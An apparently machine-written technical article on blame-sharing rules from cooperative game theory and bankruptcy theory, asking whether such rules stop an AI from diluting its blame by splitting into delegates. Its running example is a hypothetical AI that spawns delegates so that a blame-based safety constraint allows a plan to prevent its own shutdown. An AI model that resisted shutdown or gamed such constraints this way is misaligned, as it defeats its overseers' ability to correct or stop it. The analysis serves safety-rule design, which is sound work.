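# Whether blame-sharing rules stop an AI from diluting its blame by splitting into delegates

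## How blame for one harm is divided among several agents

Blame attribution is the task of dividing responsibility for a bad outcome among the agents that jointly caused it. A blame-sharing rule takes a description of the harm and of what each agent did, and assigns each agent a numerical part of the total, called its blame share. Most of the mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley and others worked out in the 1950s how partners might divide a joint gain or cost. Computer scientists later applied it to artificial agents. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) did so in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, partly in the hope of designing autonomous systems that behave morally.

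A blame share can also affect behaviour if an agent acts to keep its share low. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, compute equilibria among agents that trade responsibility against expected reward, and *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) studies agents that choose strategies to minimise the responsibility they can anticipate. Suppose a designer uses the share as a safety constraint, forbidding an AI any plan under which it would bear more than 40 per cent of the blame for preventing its own shutdown, and the rule divides blame equally among all who take part. A plan with one outside accomplice gives the AI 50 per cent, so the constraint excludes it. But if the AI first creates a delegate to do half its work, three agents take part and the AI's share drops to a third. The constraint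 then permits the plan, which still prevents the shutdown. Mu and Najib fix the set of agents at the outset, so no agent in their games can create a delegate.

Research on corrigibility, the property of an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off, gives reason to take seriously the risk that an AI will split into delegates to dilute its blame. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that such an AI should create sub-agents and successors only if these also obey shutdown commands. The paper considers penalties for bad conduct, including building agents without shutdown buttons, but rejects them: an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will search for ways to do so that its definition of "deception" misses. A penalty on blame gives an agent the same incentive to search for ways of preventing shutdown that score low on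 the measure of blame. The paper's main alternative, making the agent indifferent to its shutdown button, does not solve the problem of delegates either, because such an agent provably will not accept any loss, however small, to keep the machinery it programs responsive to that button. Later formal work still depends on a measure of some kind. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes an action for spawning sub-agents and requires each of them to be corrigible, but its bound on the probability of a violation loosens as the errors in the learned safety terms grow. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) penalises a known set of actions that create agents that do not inherit corrigibility, but leaves open how to define which actions create agents.

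### Two ways to lose an archive

In each of two cases, agents A and B destroy an archive, and the loss counts as 1. In the first, the two-copy archive, A wipes one copy and B wipes the other, and the data would have survived if either had not acted. In the second, the one-copy archive, A and B both corrupt the only copy, and either corruption alone would have ruined it.

The harm function v assigns each group of agents the harm that the group's actions are enough to cause, with v = 0 for the empty group. In the two-copy archive, v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 and v(A,B) = 1. In the one-copy archive, all three values are 1.

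When the outcome depends on chance, the values can be probabilities. Mu and Najib define v for a group as the probability of the bad outcome when the members keep to what they did and everyone else does their best to avoid it. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, which makes a crash certain, so v(1,2) = 1. If car 2 had tried to brake, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.6, so v(1) = 0.6. Car 1 would have failed with probability 0.2, so v(2) = 0.2. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would still have been 0.12. Since the cars could not have avoided that part of the risk, Mu and Najib subtract it from the total and divide the remaining 0.88.

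Three requirements for a rule that turns a harm function into shares recur in this literature under varying names. Fixed total, usually called efficiency, means that the shares add up to the whole blame for the harm. Anonymity means that shares depend on what agents do and not on their names or origin, so two agents whose actions are interchangeable in the harm function receive equal shares. The third requirement is that a null agent, one whose action never changes the harm whoever else acts, receives nothing. If a third agent C only reads the archive's log while A and B are at work, C is null, and the equal-division rule of the shutdown example wrongly assigns it a third of the blame.

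Fixed total and anonymity are enough to determine the blame shares in both archives. Swapping A and B leaves each harm function unchanged, so each agent must carry 1/2. Every rule that meets these requirements therefore agrees when there are only two interchangeable agents, and the rules differ only when another agent is added. Anonymity also prevents a rule from taking into account which agent created which.

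A further requirement is that every group carry at least the harm it could cause alone. The divisions of the fixed total that meet this requirement form the core. Game theorists devised the core for dividing gains, where a group that gets less than it could earn by itself has reason to leave. In that setting *v* is a sum of money, and *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) uses the same inequality. Blame needs a different justification, because a group cannot withdraw from a harm already done. The natural justification is that a group should not shift onto others any of the damage it could do unaided.

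In the two-copy archive, neither agent could cause any harm alone, so the core contains every division of the blame, even one that puts all of it on A. In the one-copy archive, A and B must each carry at least 1, but the total is only 1, so no division qualifies and the core is empty. The core is therefore too permissive as a test of a blame rule in the first case, and no rule can pass it in the second.

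### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for harm functions always yields exactly one answer. Imagine that the agents arrive one at a time, in random order, and charge each newcomer with the harm it adds to the group already present. The Shapley value of an agent is its average charge over all possible orders or, as *Cost-sharing in Parking Games* (2023) puts it for costs, its expected marginal cost when every order is equally likely. With two agents there are only two orders:

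| Order of arrival | Two-copy archive | One-copy archive |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A adds 0, B adds 1 | A adds 1, B adds 0 |
| B, then A | A adds 1, B adds 0 | A adds 0, B adds 1 |
| Average | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The blame falls on the agent that completes the destruction in the two-copy archive, and on the agent that acts first in the one-copy archive. Averaging over every order in which the agents could act gives them equal shares in both cases, because each agent comes first, and last, equally often.

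For n agents the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The second bracket is the harm that i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For the first car at the junction this gives ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and for the second ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The car with the better brakes carries more of the blame because it had the better chance of stopping.

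The Shapley value is popular largely because of uniqueness theorems. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate one for blame. Under it, the Shapley value is the only rule that keeps the total fixed, treats agents with equal contributions equally, and bases each agent's share only on its marginal contributions, without lowering the share when those contributions rise. It also gives no blame to agents that contribute nothing. But they found that meeting the usual fairness requirements does not guarantee that a rule rewards better conduct, which matters if penalties depend on an agent's share. An agent can switch to a policy that produces better results overall, while the other agents' behaviour stays the same, and receive more blame.

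The Shapley value also does not always lie in the core, and it cannot for the one-copy archive, where the core is empty. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) describes the two as unrelated in general, with an important exception for convex games. A harm function is convex if an agent always adds at least as much harm to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it. The harm function for the two-copy archive is convex because B adds 0 on its own and 1 once A is there, whereas in the one-copy archive B adds 1 on its own and 0 once A is there. So when the agents' actions reinforce one another, the Shapley value gives each group at least as much blame as the harm it could cause alone, but it may give a group less when their actions duplicate one another.

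### Dividends

Another way to compute the Shapley value uses dividends, which show more clearly where each share comes from. A group's dividend is the part of the harm that arises only when all its members act, minus what its subgroups account for. If d is the dividend, then d(A) = v(A) for a single agent and d(A,B) = v(A,B) − d(A) − d(B) for a pair. For a larger group, the dividend is v of the whole group minus the dividends of all the smaller groups within it.

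In the two-copy archive, d(A) = d(B) = 0 and d(A,B) = 1, so the whole loss belongs to the pair. In the one-copy archive, d(A) = d(B) = 1 and d(A,B) = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The negative number corrects a double count, since d(A) and d(B) each include the entire loss.

The Shapley value divides every dividend equally among the members of its group:

φᵢ = Σ d(S) / |S|, summed over all groups S that contain i.

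This is because any harm function is a sum of pieces, one for each group S, where the piece for S adds d(S) once all of S has arrived and nothing before that. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so we can divide each piece separately. Agents outside S add nothing to its piece, and the last member of S to arrive adds all of d(S). Each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets d(S)/|S|. Each agent's share is therefore 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 in the two-copy archive and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the one-copy archive.

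The car example has both kinds of term. Once the unavoidable 0.12 is subtracted from every value, car 1 has a dividend of 0.48 and car 2 has one of 0.08, which leaves 0.88 − 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.32 for the pair. Adding half of that, 0.16, to each car's own dividend recovers 0.64 and 0.24. The divisor |S| counts agents, so a dividend that two agents share equally is divided equally among three if one of them acts through two others.

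### What a group could have prevented

So far, v has measured the harm that a group's actions are enough to cause. We can also measure the harm the group could have prevented by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. Triantafyllou and colleagues do this by measuring how much better the joint result would have been if the group's members had chosen the best policies available to them. In terms of v, the harm that a group S could have prevented is v(N) − v(N∖S), where N is the group of all agents and N∖S is everyone outside S.

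On this reading, the scores for the two archives swap. In the two-copy archive, either agent could have saved the data by holding back, so A, B and the pair each score 1. In the one-copy archive, neither agent could have saved the data alone, so A and B each score 0 and the pair scores 1.

The Shapley value is the same whether it is calculated from the harm caused or the preventable harm. If P is the group of agents who arrive before i, then i adds v(N∖P) − v(N∖(P ∪ {i})) to the preventable harm. In the reverse order, everyone outside P except i arrives before i, so i adds the same amount to the harm caused. Every order has one reverse, so the two averages match. In the car example, car 1 could have prevented 0.8 by itself, car 2 could have prevented 0.4, and the two together could have prevented 0.88. Car 1's share is therefore ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (0.88 − 0.4) = 0.64, as before.

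The core is less robust. If every group must carry at least the harm it could have prevented, the two-copy archive has an empty core and the one-copy archive allows any division, the reverse of the earlier result. Triantafyllou and colleagues reverse the inequality, requiring that no group carry more than it could have prevented. If total blame is fixed at v(N), this is the original core again, because when S carries at most v(N) − v(N∖S), the others carry at least v(N∖S). In the one-copy archive, the requirement means that neither agent may carry any blame, so nobody is blamed for a loss of 1. The divisions the core allows therefore depend on the harm function and the direction of the inequality.

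### Weights in place of a harm function

All this requires knowing the harm for every group of agents. Two agents form three non-empty groups, and ten form 1,023. *Cost-sharing in Parking Games* cites a 1992 result by Faigle and Kern that any method for computing the Shapley value of arbitrary functions must look up the values of exponentially many groups.

A much simpler model gives each agent a single number, its weight, which measures its contribution to the harm. A total is then divided using the weights alone, most simply in proportion to them. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, use weights in a supply network. A shock forces one firm to cancel a contract, the firm left without its delivery cancels one of its own, and so on down to a final buyer. Charging each firm only for the direct loss it causes can work badly,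 because the first firm will cancel a contract worth 1 rather than one worth slightly more, even if the cheaper cancellation sets off a long chain of further losses. Under the rules they favour, each firm pays a fixed fraction of the total loss, whichever contracts are cancelled, and so has reason to keep that total down. The fractions depend only on the network. One set of them, based on the number of paths through the network on which a firm lies, equals the Shapley value of a game that counts such paths, so weights can be derived from a function on groups even where the rule itself doesn't use that function.

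When harms add up, the two models agree. If A deletes 30 irreplaceable files and B deletes 70 others, then v(A) = 30, v(B) = 70 and v(A,B) = 100. The pair has no dividend, and the Shapley shares are 30 and 70, the same as the weights. In the archive examples, however, the weights don't show whether there were two copies or only one. If A issued three deletion commands and B issued one, and the commands serve as weights, a rule can use only the numbers 3 and 1 and the total harm of 1. It must therefore divide the blame the same way in both cases.

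To add a delegate to a model with a harm function, the modeler must specify what harm every group containing the delegate could cause, and in particular whether the delegate can do its creator's part alone or only together with another agent. In a model with weights, the modeler must instead specify how much of the creator's weight passes to the delegate and whether the parts still add up to the original weight.

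## What counts as diluting blame by splitting

When an agent divides its work among delegates, its own share is the blame it still carries itself, and its family share is the sum of its own share and the shares of all the delegates it created. Splitting can lower the own share while raising the family share. Under equal division, each of n agents carries 1/n. If one of them acts through a family of k agents, itself and k − 1 delegates, then n + k − 1 agents take part. The original agent's own share falls to 1/(n + k − 1), but its family share rises to k/(n + k − 1). The family share rises whenever there is at least one delegate and at least one agent outside the family, because k/(n + k − 1) exceeds 1/n exactly when (n − 1)(k − 1) is greater than 0.

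In the shutdown example, where the AI has one outside accomplice, the shares are:

| Size of the AI's family | AI's own share | Family share | Accomplice's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

The 40 per cent limit would forbid the plan in every row if it applied to the family share. The accomplice's share also falls, although the accomplice does nothing differently.

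Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, obtain the same family shares from the Shapley value when nothing happens unless everyone takes part. They study payments to people who supply training data and can register under several names. With two suppliers, registering a second name raises the splitter's total share by 1/6, and a third name adds another 1/12, so a supplier who pays a fixed cost per name will eventually stop adding names. The extra share is income for a supplier but blame for a family of agents.

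### Why the own share cannot be protected

No rule that keeps the total fixed and treats agents anonymously can protect an agent's own share against every split. Suppose an agent destroys an archive alone and carries the whole blame, 1. Now suppose it instead acts through k agents, itself included, whose parts are interchangeable. Anonymity makes their shares equal, and the shares still add up to 1, so the original agent's own share falls to 1/k while the family share stays at 1. Three agents are enough to bring the own share below a limit of 40 per cent, and eleven are enough to bring it below 10 per cent.

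The original agent's blame can drop even further if the rule also assigns no blame to null agents. If the delegates do all the destroying and the harm function does not count creating delegates as an action, the original is a null agent and gets no blame.

The argument has three premises that a designer might reject. One is that delegates can carry blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports general agreement that a definition of moral responsibility must combine causality, intention and knowledge, and describes a framework with nine factors, including capability and autonomy. A script that deletes files on command has neither intentions nor knowledge, so it is a tool whose actions belong to the agent that ran it, and running it doesn't split the blame. But a copy of the AI would know and intend as much as the original does. A designer could reply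 that a delegate bound to obey lacks autonomy, but the AI that creates the delegates decides how much discretion they have. An AI that wants to dilute its blame therefore has a reason to build delegates that qualify as responsible agents.

Another premise is that the total blame is fixed. Friedenberg and Halpern adopt it because they aim to divide all of a group's blame among its members, but they acknowledge that others disagree. The philosopher Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility is not always divisible, just as no single ingredient accounts for a definite part of a stew's flavour. The law sometimes makes defendants jointly and severally liable, so that the injured party can recover the full damages from any one of them. If every culprit likewise carried the full blame, creating delegates would not lower the original AI's share. But Friedenberg and Halpern doubt that the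 legal doctrine measures blame, and think it more likely that the law considers other things as well when it imposes penalties.

Splitting can still lower an agent's own share when the shares need not add up to a fixed total. In their 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose such a rule, called average participation. For each group, the rule divides the harm the group could have prevented equally among its pivotal members, those whose conduct can make a difference. It then averages each agent's shares over all non-empty groups. A sole culprit's share is 1. If it splits into two agents who must both act to cause the harm, either could have prevented it, alone or with the other, so each has a share of (1 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2. If either agent is enough to cause the harm, only the pair could have prevented it, so each has a share of (0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/6. The own share falls in both cases, and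 in the second the family share also falls, to 1/3.

A similar problem arises for Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility, which *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) tries to repair. An agent's degree of responsibility under this definition depends on how many actions must be changed or kept harmless to avert the outcome, and on how many of those actions are causes that belong to the agent. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it later if the first dose had been missing. Saving the victim requires removing the first dose and ruling out the second. Only the first is a cause, so the assassin's degree is 1/2, whereas an assassin with no back-up plan has a degree of 1. The repair leaves an agent's own back-up actions out of the count,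 which brings the degree back to 1. But if the assassin creates a delegate to stand by with the second dose, the back-up action belongs to another agent, so the repair does not apply and the assassin's degree is 1/2 again. The delegate never needed to act and has a degree of 0, so the family share has also halved.

The last premise is that the rule ignores which agent created which. A rule that uses this information can treat agents differently, for instance by assigning delegates' blame to their creator, but the judge may not have the information. In *Split Manipulations in Cost Sharing of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree*, Todo and Yokoo study people who share the cost of a network and can add false accounts to it. They assume that the designer can see the accounts but not who owns them. Burnat and Davidson point out that if a supplier divides its data among several names, the data may contain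 nothing that links those names. The buyer then needs other evidence, such as account records or identity checks.

The difficulty remains even if the harm function includes the creation of a delegate as another action. Suppose the original creates one delegate, which destroys the archive by itself. The harm requires both the creation and the destruction, so the two agents are interchangeable in the harm function, like the agents in the two-copy archive. Under anonymity, each therefore gets 1/2 of the blame.

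The economic theorems about splitting avoid this problem because they concern the family share. In Todo and Yokoo's model, a person who adds accounts pays the charges on all of them. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (De Frutos, 1999) gives the example of a bank that divides its claim on a bankrupt firm among its subsidiaries, and counts everything the subsidiaries receive toward the bank's total. The theorems protect against splitting by an AI only if the AI answers for its delegates' blame as well as its own.

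### What a split leaves unchanged

An agent that splits does the same things as before with the same effects, and only the ownership of its actions becomes finer. In the causal models that Friedenberg and Halpern use, a map assigns each action to an agent, and a split changes that map while leaving the equations that link actions to outcomes as they were. (Their own model allows each agent only one action, so the modeller must first list the original's conduct as several actions.)

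Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, define splitting exactly for functions that assign a value to each group. They first define a merger, which replaces a group T with a single player and gives every group containing that player the value it had when it contained all of T. A split does the reverse, replacing one player with a family of players. The harm stays the same for every group that contains the whole family or none of it, so the modeller has to supply new values only for groups that contain part of the family.

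For example, let A in the two-copy archive split into A₁ and A₂. The old harm function determines that A₁ and A₂ together cause 0 without B and 1 with B, and that B alone causes 0. It does not determine what A₁ could do without A₂, or A₂ without A₁. There are two pure ways to fill this gap:

- **Redundant delegates:** any one member of the family is enough to do the original agent's part. A₁ and A₂ might each send a command that would wipe A's copy by itself. A group containing either of them causes as much harm as the same group with A would have caused.
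- **Jointly needed delegates:** all members of the family must act for the original agent's part to be done. A₁ might unlock the copy so that A₂ can wipe it. A group that contains only one of them causes as much harm as it would have caused without A.

| Group | Harm if redundant | Harm if jointly needed |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ alone | 0 | 0 |
| A₁ and A₂ | 0 | 0 |
| A₁ and B, or A₂ and B | 1 | 0 |
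| A₁, A₂ and B | 1 | 1 |

Equal division gives the same answer in both columns because it only counts agents, but a rule that uses the harm function may give different answers. Mixed cases include a family of three in which any two members are enough to cause the harm, or one in which each member does part of the damage.

Burnat and Davidson draw a related distinction between a pure partition, in which a supplier divides its data among several names, and a replication split, in which the same data appear under several names. Their categories depend on what each name holds, whereas whether delegates are redundant or jointly needed depends on what each agent can do. The halves of a partitioned dataset may be useless apart, like jointly needed delegates, or each may have some value by itself.

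In a model with weights, a split leaves the total harm and everyone else's weight unchanged, and the family's weights add up to the original's weight. De Frutos defines splitting a claim this way.

The definition excludes delegates that change the harm. Todo and Yokoo describe a user who can join a network at a cost of 1. If the user adds a false account at a well-placed point, the connection can run through that point at no cost. Any rule that charges users exactly what the network costs must then charge this user 1 before the split and 0 after it, so no such rule can resist every added account. They note that a designer might hesitate to prevent this, since it makes the network cheaper. Similarly, if a delegate backed up the archive before the original wiped it, the family's lower share of blame would reflect a smaller loss.

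Recruiting an independent agent differs from splitting because the recruit brings actions and choices that were never the recruiter's, and because the recruit's blame does not count towards the recruiter's family share.

### Split-proof, merge-proof and neutral rules

A rule φ assigns blame shares. When an agent i splits into a family F, we compare i's share before the split, φᵢ, with the family's share afterwards, the sum of φⱼ over all j in F.

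- **Split-proof:** the family share is at least φᵢ, for every harm, every agent and every split. No agent can lower its family share by splitting.
- **Merge-proof:** the family share is at most φᵢ in every such comparison. No group of agents can lower its total blame by acting as one agent.
- **Neutral:** the two are always equal, so the rule is both split-proof and merge-proof.

Comparing the same two numbers tests both properties, because a merger is a split in reverse. Equal division is split-proof but not merge-proof. If two of three agents merge, their total blame drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Under a rule with a fixed total, a case with a sole culprit can't distinguish the two properties, because its family carries all the blame whether or not the culprit splits. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no anonymous rule with a fixed total is neutral for harm functions.

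The definitions cover splits into any number of agents, because a rule that resists a small split may fail against a larger one. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives an example from voting, where each player has a weight and the Shapley value measures its power. One player starts with a power of 1/2. Any split into two identities with positive whole-number weights raises its total power to 2/3, but splitting into five identities of weight 1 lowers it to 1/6. If these numbers were blame shares, testing only splits with one delegate would suggest that splitting always increases the player's blame, even though creating four delegates could cut it to a third of its original level. Knudsen and Østerdal note that a rule can likewise resist mergers between two players and still fail against mergers of larger groups.

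### Reading payoff results as results about blame

Most of the relevant theorems concern shares of something people want. Knudsen and Østerdal call a rule merging-proof if players never receive more in total by merging, and splitting-proof if a player never receives more in total by splitting. Agents who want less blame have the opposite incentives, so the names must change places while the inequalities stay the same:

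| Comparison | Name when shares are payoffs | Name when shares are blame |
|---|---|---|
| Total apart is at least the share as one agent | Merging-proof, or no advantageous merging | Split-proof |
| Total apart is at most the share as one agent | Splitting-proof, or no advantageous splitting | Merge-proof |
| The two are always equal | Non-manipulable | Neutral |

Knudsen and Østerdal use the payoff names in the table, so they list equal division as merging-proof, although for blame it is split-proof. De Frutos uses "no advantageous merging", "no advantageous splitting" and "non-manipulable". Burnat and Davidson call a payment rule false-name-proof if extra names never raise a supplier's total, which for blame means that splitting never raises the family share. Todo and Yokoo divide costs, so their term "split-proof" keeps its meaning for blame.

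In an example from de Frutos, four creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400 from a bankrupt firm that has 400 left. When the money covers no more than half of all claims, the Talmudic rule pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than half of their claim. The creditors receive 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the largest creditor divides its claim into two claims of 200, each new claim receives 87.5, so the creditor's total rises from 125 to 175. Now let the claims be the weights of four agents and the 400 be the harm to be divided. The calculation is the same, but the 50 that the largest creditor gains by splitting becomes extra blame for the agent with weight 400.

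With a larger total, the culprit can benefit from splitting. When the firm has 700 left, the Talmudic rule instead divides the shortfall of 300, giving every creditor the same loss up to half of its claim. De Frutos finds that the two smallest creditors receive about 167 together if they stay separate and 200 if they merge. Similarly, a single agent with their combined weight of 300 would carry 200 of the blame, and could reduce this to about 167 by splitting into agents with weights of 100 and 200. The Talmudic rule is therefore neither split-proof nor merge-proof.

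A second result in de Frutos checks the translation. Every rule that pays no creditor more than its claim has a dual, which divides the shortfall by assigning each creditor its loss, meaning its claim minus its payment. Claims add up in a merger, so if merging never raises a group's total payment under the original rule, it never lowers the group's total loss. The dual is then merge-proof when we read its shares as blame. De Frutos treats the dual's shares as payments and proves that it satisfies "no advantageous splitting", which agrees with the table.

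## Blame in proportion to a measured contribution

For harm functions, Knudsen and Østerdal's theorem rules out any anonymous rule that is neutral and keeps the total fixed. The weights model, which reduces each agent's part in the harm to a single number, does allow a neutral rule, and under mild conditions it allows only one. This is the proportional rule, which gives agent i the blame share

xᵢ = (wᵢ / W) × E,

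where wᵢ is the agent's weight, W is the sum of all the weights and E is the total blame.

Suppose A has a weight of 6, B has a weight of 4 and the total blame is 5. A carries 3 and B carries 2. If A passes half its work to a delegate, A and the delegate each have a weight of 3 and carry 1.5, so the family share is still 3. B's share stays at 2, and a judge can calculate it without knowing how many agents account for the other 6 units of weight. This assumes that the family's weights add up to A's original weight, which depends on how the judge measures contributions.

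### Why no other rule is neutral

De Frutos proves that the proportional rule is the only neutral rule that keeps the total fixed, never assigns negative blame and applies to any number of agents. In this version of the theorem, the total blame cannot exceed the total weight.

If all agents except i merge, neutrality keeps their combined share the same. Because the total blame is fixed, i's share also stays the same. An agent's share can therefore depend only on its own weight, the total weight and the total blame.

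We can split A and B, which have weights of 6 and 4, into ten agents with a weight of 1 each. Anonymity divides the total blame of 5 equally among them, so each carries 0.5. When six of these agents merge back into A, neutrality gives A 6 × 0.5 = 3. The other four merge into B, which carries 4 × 0.5 = 2. The same argument works whenever the weights are whole multiples of a common unit, so an agent with s of the t units carries s/t of the blame.

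The theorem doesn't have to assume anonymity, because neutrality already implies that equal weights carry equal blame. Suppose that i and j both have weight d but i carries more blame. Compare the case where everyone except i merges into a third agent, k, with the case where everyone except j does. By the argument about mergers, i still carries more blame against k than j does. But if i gives half its weight to a delegate named j, or j gives half its weight to a delegate named i, the result is the same three agents with the same weights. The two family shares must then be equal, which contradicts the assumption.

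A rule that relies on names shows how neutrality can fail. Suppose the agent with the lowest number carries all the blame, and agents 1, 2 and 3 take part. If 1 and 3 merge and act under the number 3, then 2 has the lowest number, and the total blame of the merged pair drops from everything to nothing. (De Frutos discusses the same rule for payments, where a creditor gains by splitting and giving one part a low number.)

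Some weights, such as 1 and √2, have no common unit, so the last step is to bound an agent's blame from above and below. A larger weight never carries less blame than a smaller one, because its owner could split into one agent with the smaller weight and another with the difference, and the second agent can't carry negative blame. Suppose A has 1/√2 of the total weight, or about 0.70711. If we divide the total into 1,024 equal units, A has more than 724 of them and fewer than 725, so its share of the blame lies between 724/1,024 and 725/1,024, or about 0.7070 and 0.7080. Repeatedly doubling the number of units shrinks this gap toward zero, so A's share of the blame must equal its share of the weight.

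This step needs a regularity condition, and the one used here is that no share is negative. For a given total weight and total blame, neutrality requires a share function a with a(x + y) = a(x) + a(y), and this equation has other solutions besides the multiples of x. Those solutions take arbitrarily large positive and negative values on every interval, so they would assign some agents enormous blame and others enormous negative blame.

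### How the conditions became weaker

Barry O'Neill proved the first version of the theorem in 1982, in work on dividing estates. Besides neutrality and a fixed total, he assumed anonymity, continuity at one or more points, and that adding an agent with zero weight does not change the other shares. In 1988 Youngsub Chun showed that the condition on zero-weight agents was unnecessary, and allowed the total to be larger than the sum of the weights. De Frutos then replaced anonymity and continuity with non-negative shares.

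*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai 2005, published in a journal in 2007) weakened the conditions further. It is enough that at least one agent's share has a floor or a ceiling over some range of weights, and only mergers of two agents at a time need to be tested. The total blame can be any function of the total weight, which matters for harms such as pollution, where twice the discharge may do more than twice the damage. Three possible agents are enough, whereas the earlier theorems assumed an unlimited supply. With only two, the only possible merger creates a single agent that carries all the blame, as the pair did before, so every rule with a fixed total passes the test.

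Hervé Moulin's 1987 result concerns a different manipulation, in which agents move weight among themselves without changing their number. An AI might do this by handing work to an existing partner. More rules resist this. According to Ju and colleagues, Moulin characterised every mixture of equal and proportional division,

xᵢ = α × E/n + (1 − α) × (wᵢ/W) × E,

where n is the number of agents and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, A carries 2.75 in the example. But if A creates a delegate, its family share rises to about 3.17, because the new agent brings another portion of the equally divided part. The mixture is therefore not neutral unless α = 0. Ju and colleagues prove that neutrality is equivalent to resistance to such transfers together with two conditions on agents with zero weight: they carry no blame, and their presence does not affect anyone else's share.

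Their theorem also covers contributions that a judge measures in several ways. Suppose A deleted 60 of the 100 files lost in an incident and caused one of its four hours of downtime. A neutral rule with a fixed total and no negative shares must divide the blame proportionally under each measure and then take a weighted average. If both measures count equally, A carries (0.60 + 0.25)/2 = 42.5 per cent of the blame. The judge can choose the weights and let them depend on the total files and hours, but not on how the agents divided them. Ju and colleagues use such weights to put bonds ahead of shares in a bankruptcy. A blame rule could similarly assign blame for deliberate damage first and leave only the remainder for careless damage.

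### Equal shares and equal exemptions

Two other rules from the literature on bankruptcy fail to be neutral in opposite directions. The capped-equal rule, which economists call constrained equal awards, gives everyone the same share, except that nobody carries more than their own weight. The equal-exemption rule, or constrained equal losses, subtracts the same amount from every weight and charges the rest, with a share of zero for any agent whose weight is smaller than the exemption. On the weights of 6 and 4 with a total blame of 5, splitting A into two agents with a weight of 3 has these effects:

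| Rule | Shares of A and B before | Shares of A, its delegate and B after | A's family share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 and 2 | 1.5, 1.5 and 2 | stays at 3 |
| Capped-equal | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.67, 1.67 and 1.67 | rises from 2.5 to 3.33 |
| Equal-exemption | 3.5 and 1.5 | 1.33, 1.33 and 2.33 | falls from 3.5 to 2.67 |

Under the capped-equal rule, assigning 2.5 to each of the three agents would total 7.5, which is too much. The common share has to fall to 1.67, so B bears less blame and the family bears more. Under the equal-exemption rule, A and B each had an exemption of 2.5. Giving all three agents that exemption would assign only 2.5 in blame, which is too little. The exemption has to fall to 1.67, so B bears more blame and the family bears less.

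Which of these happens depends on the shape of the function that turns an agent's weight into its share. De Frutos considers rules that are continuous, treat equal weights equally and are consistent. A rule is consistent if, when some agents leave with their shares, dividing the remaining blame among the rest by the same rule leaves their shares unchanged. Each such rule has a function h that gives an agent's share as h(λ, w), where w is the agent's weight and λ is a number, the same for all agents, chosen so that the shares add up to the total. The function is λw for the proportional rule, min{λ, w} for the capped-equal rule and max{0, w − λ} for the equal-exemption rule.

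If h is concave in the weight, so that each additional unit of weight adds no more blame than the one before, the rule is split-proof for blame. If h is convex, so that each additional unit adds at least as much as the one before, the rule is merge-proof. De Frutos proves, with the names reversed for payments, that these conditions are necessary and sufficient. Only a straight line is both concave and convex, so again only the proportional rule is both split-proof and merge-proof. The Talmudic rule's behaviour is mixed because its function changes with the total. When the total is at most half the combined weights, the function is min{λ, w/2}, which is concave. Above that point it is max{w/2, w − λ}, which is convex.

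Within this class, the split-proof rules spread blame at least as evenly as the proportional rule does, and the capped-equal rule spreads it most evenly. This can give minor contributors a disproportionate share of the blame. If two agents have weights of 9 and 1 and the total blame is 2, the capped-equal rule gives each agent 1. The rule discourages splitting, but it also gives agents a reason to merge.

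### Excusing small contributions

The equal-exemption rule fails to prevent splitting because every new agent gets its own exemption. Other ways of excusing small contributions have the same weakness. Suppose an agent that carries blame x divides its weight into k equal parts. An anonymous rule gives the parts equal shares, and if the rule is also split-proof, those shares add up to at least x, so each part carries at least x/k. The rule therefore can't assign the parts less blame per unit of weight than it assigned the whole agent. If the whole agent carried any blame, each part must carry some too, however small it is.

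A fixed threshold is the simplest example. Suppose a rule excuses every agent with a weight below 2 and divides the blame among the others in proportion to their weights. A and B carry 3 and 2 units of blame, as before. If A splits into four agents with a weight of 1.5 each, the rule excuses all four and B carries all 5 units.

Under the equal-exemption rule, the exemption shrinks as agents join, but it may not shrink fast enough to stop an AI from shedding blame by splitting. If A has a weight of 6, B has a weight of 4 and the total blame is 3, the exemption is 3.5, so A carries 2.5 and B carries 0.5. If A then splits into six agents with a weight of 1 each, the exemption falls to 1. That still covers all six agents, so B carries all 3.

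Small contributions might be excused because tracing every minor participant in a harm takes effort, and blame for a trivial part can seem unfair. But an agent with a weight of 1 could be an independent agent that did little or one of six equal parts of an agent that did a great deal. A designer who knows only the weights must blame both at the full rate or excuse both. Excusing only the independent agent requires more information, such as which agents belong to the same family.

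### A family of rules between the extremes

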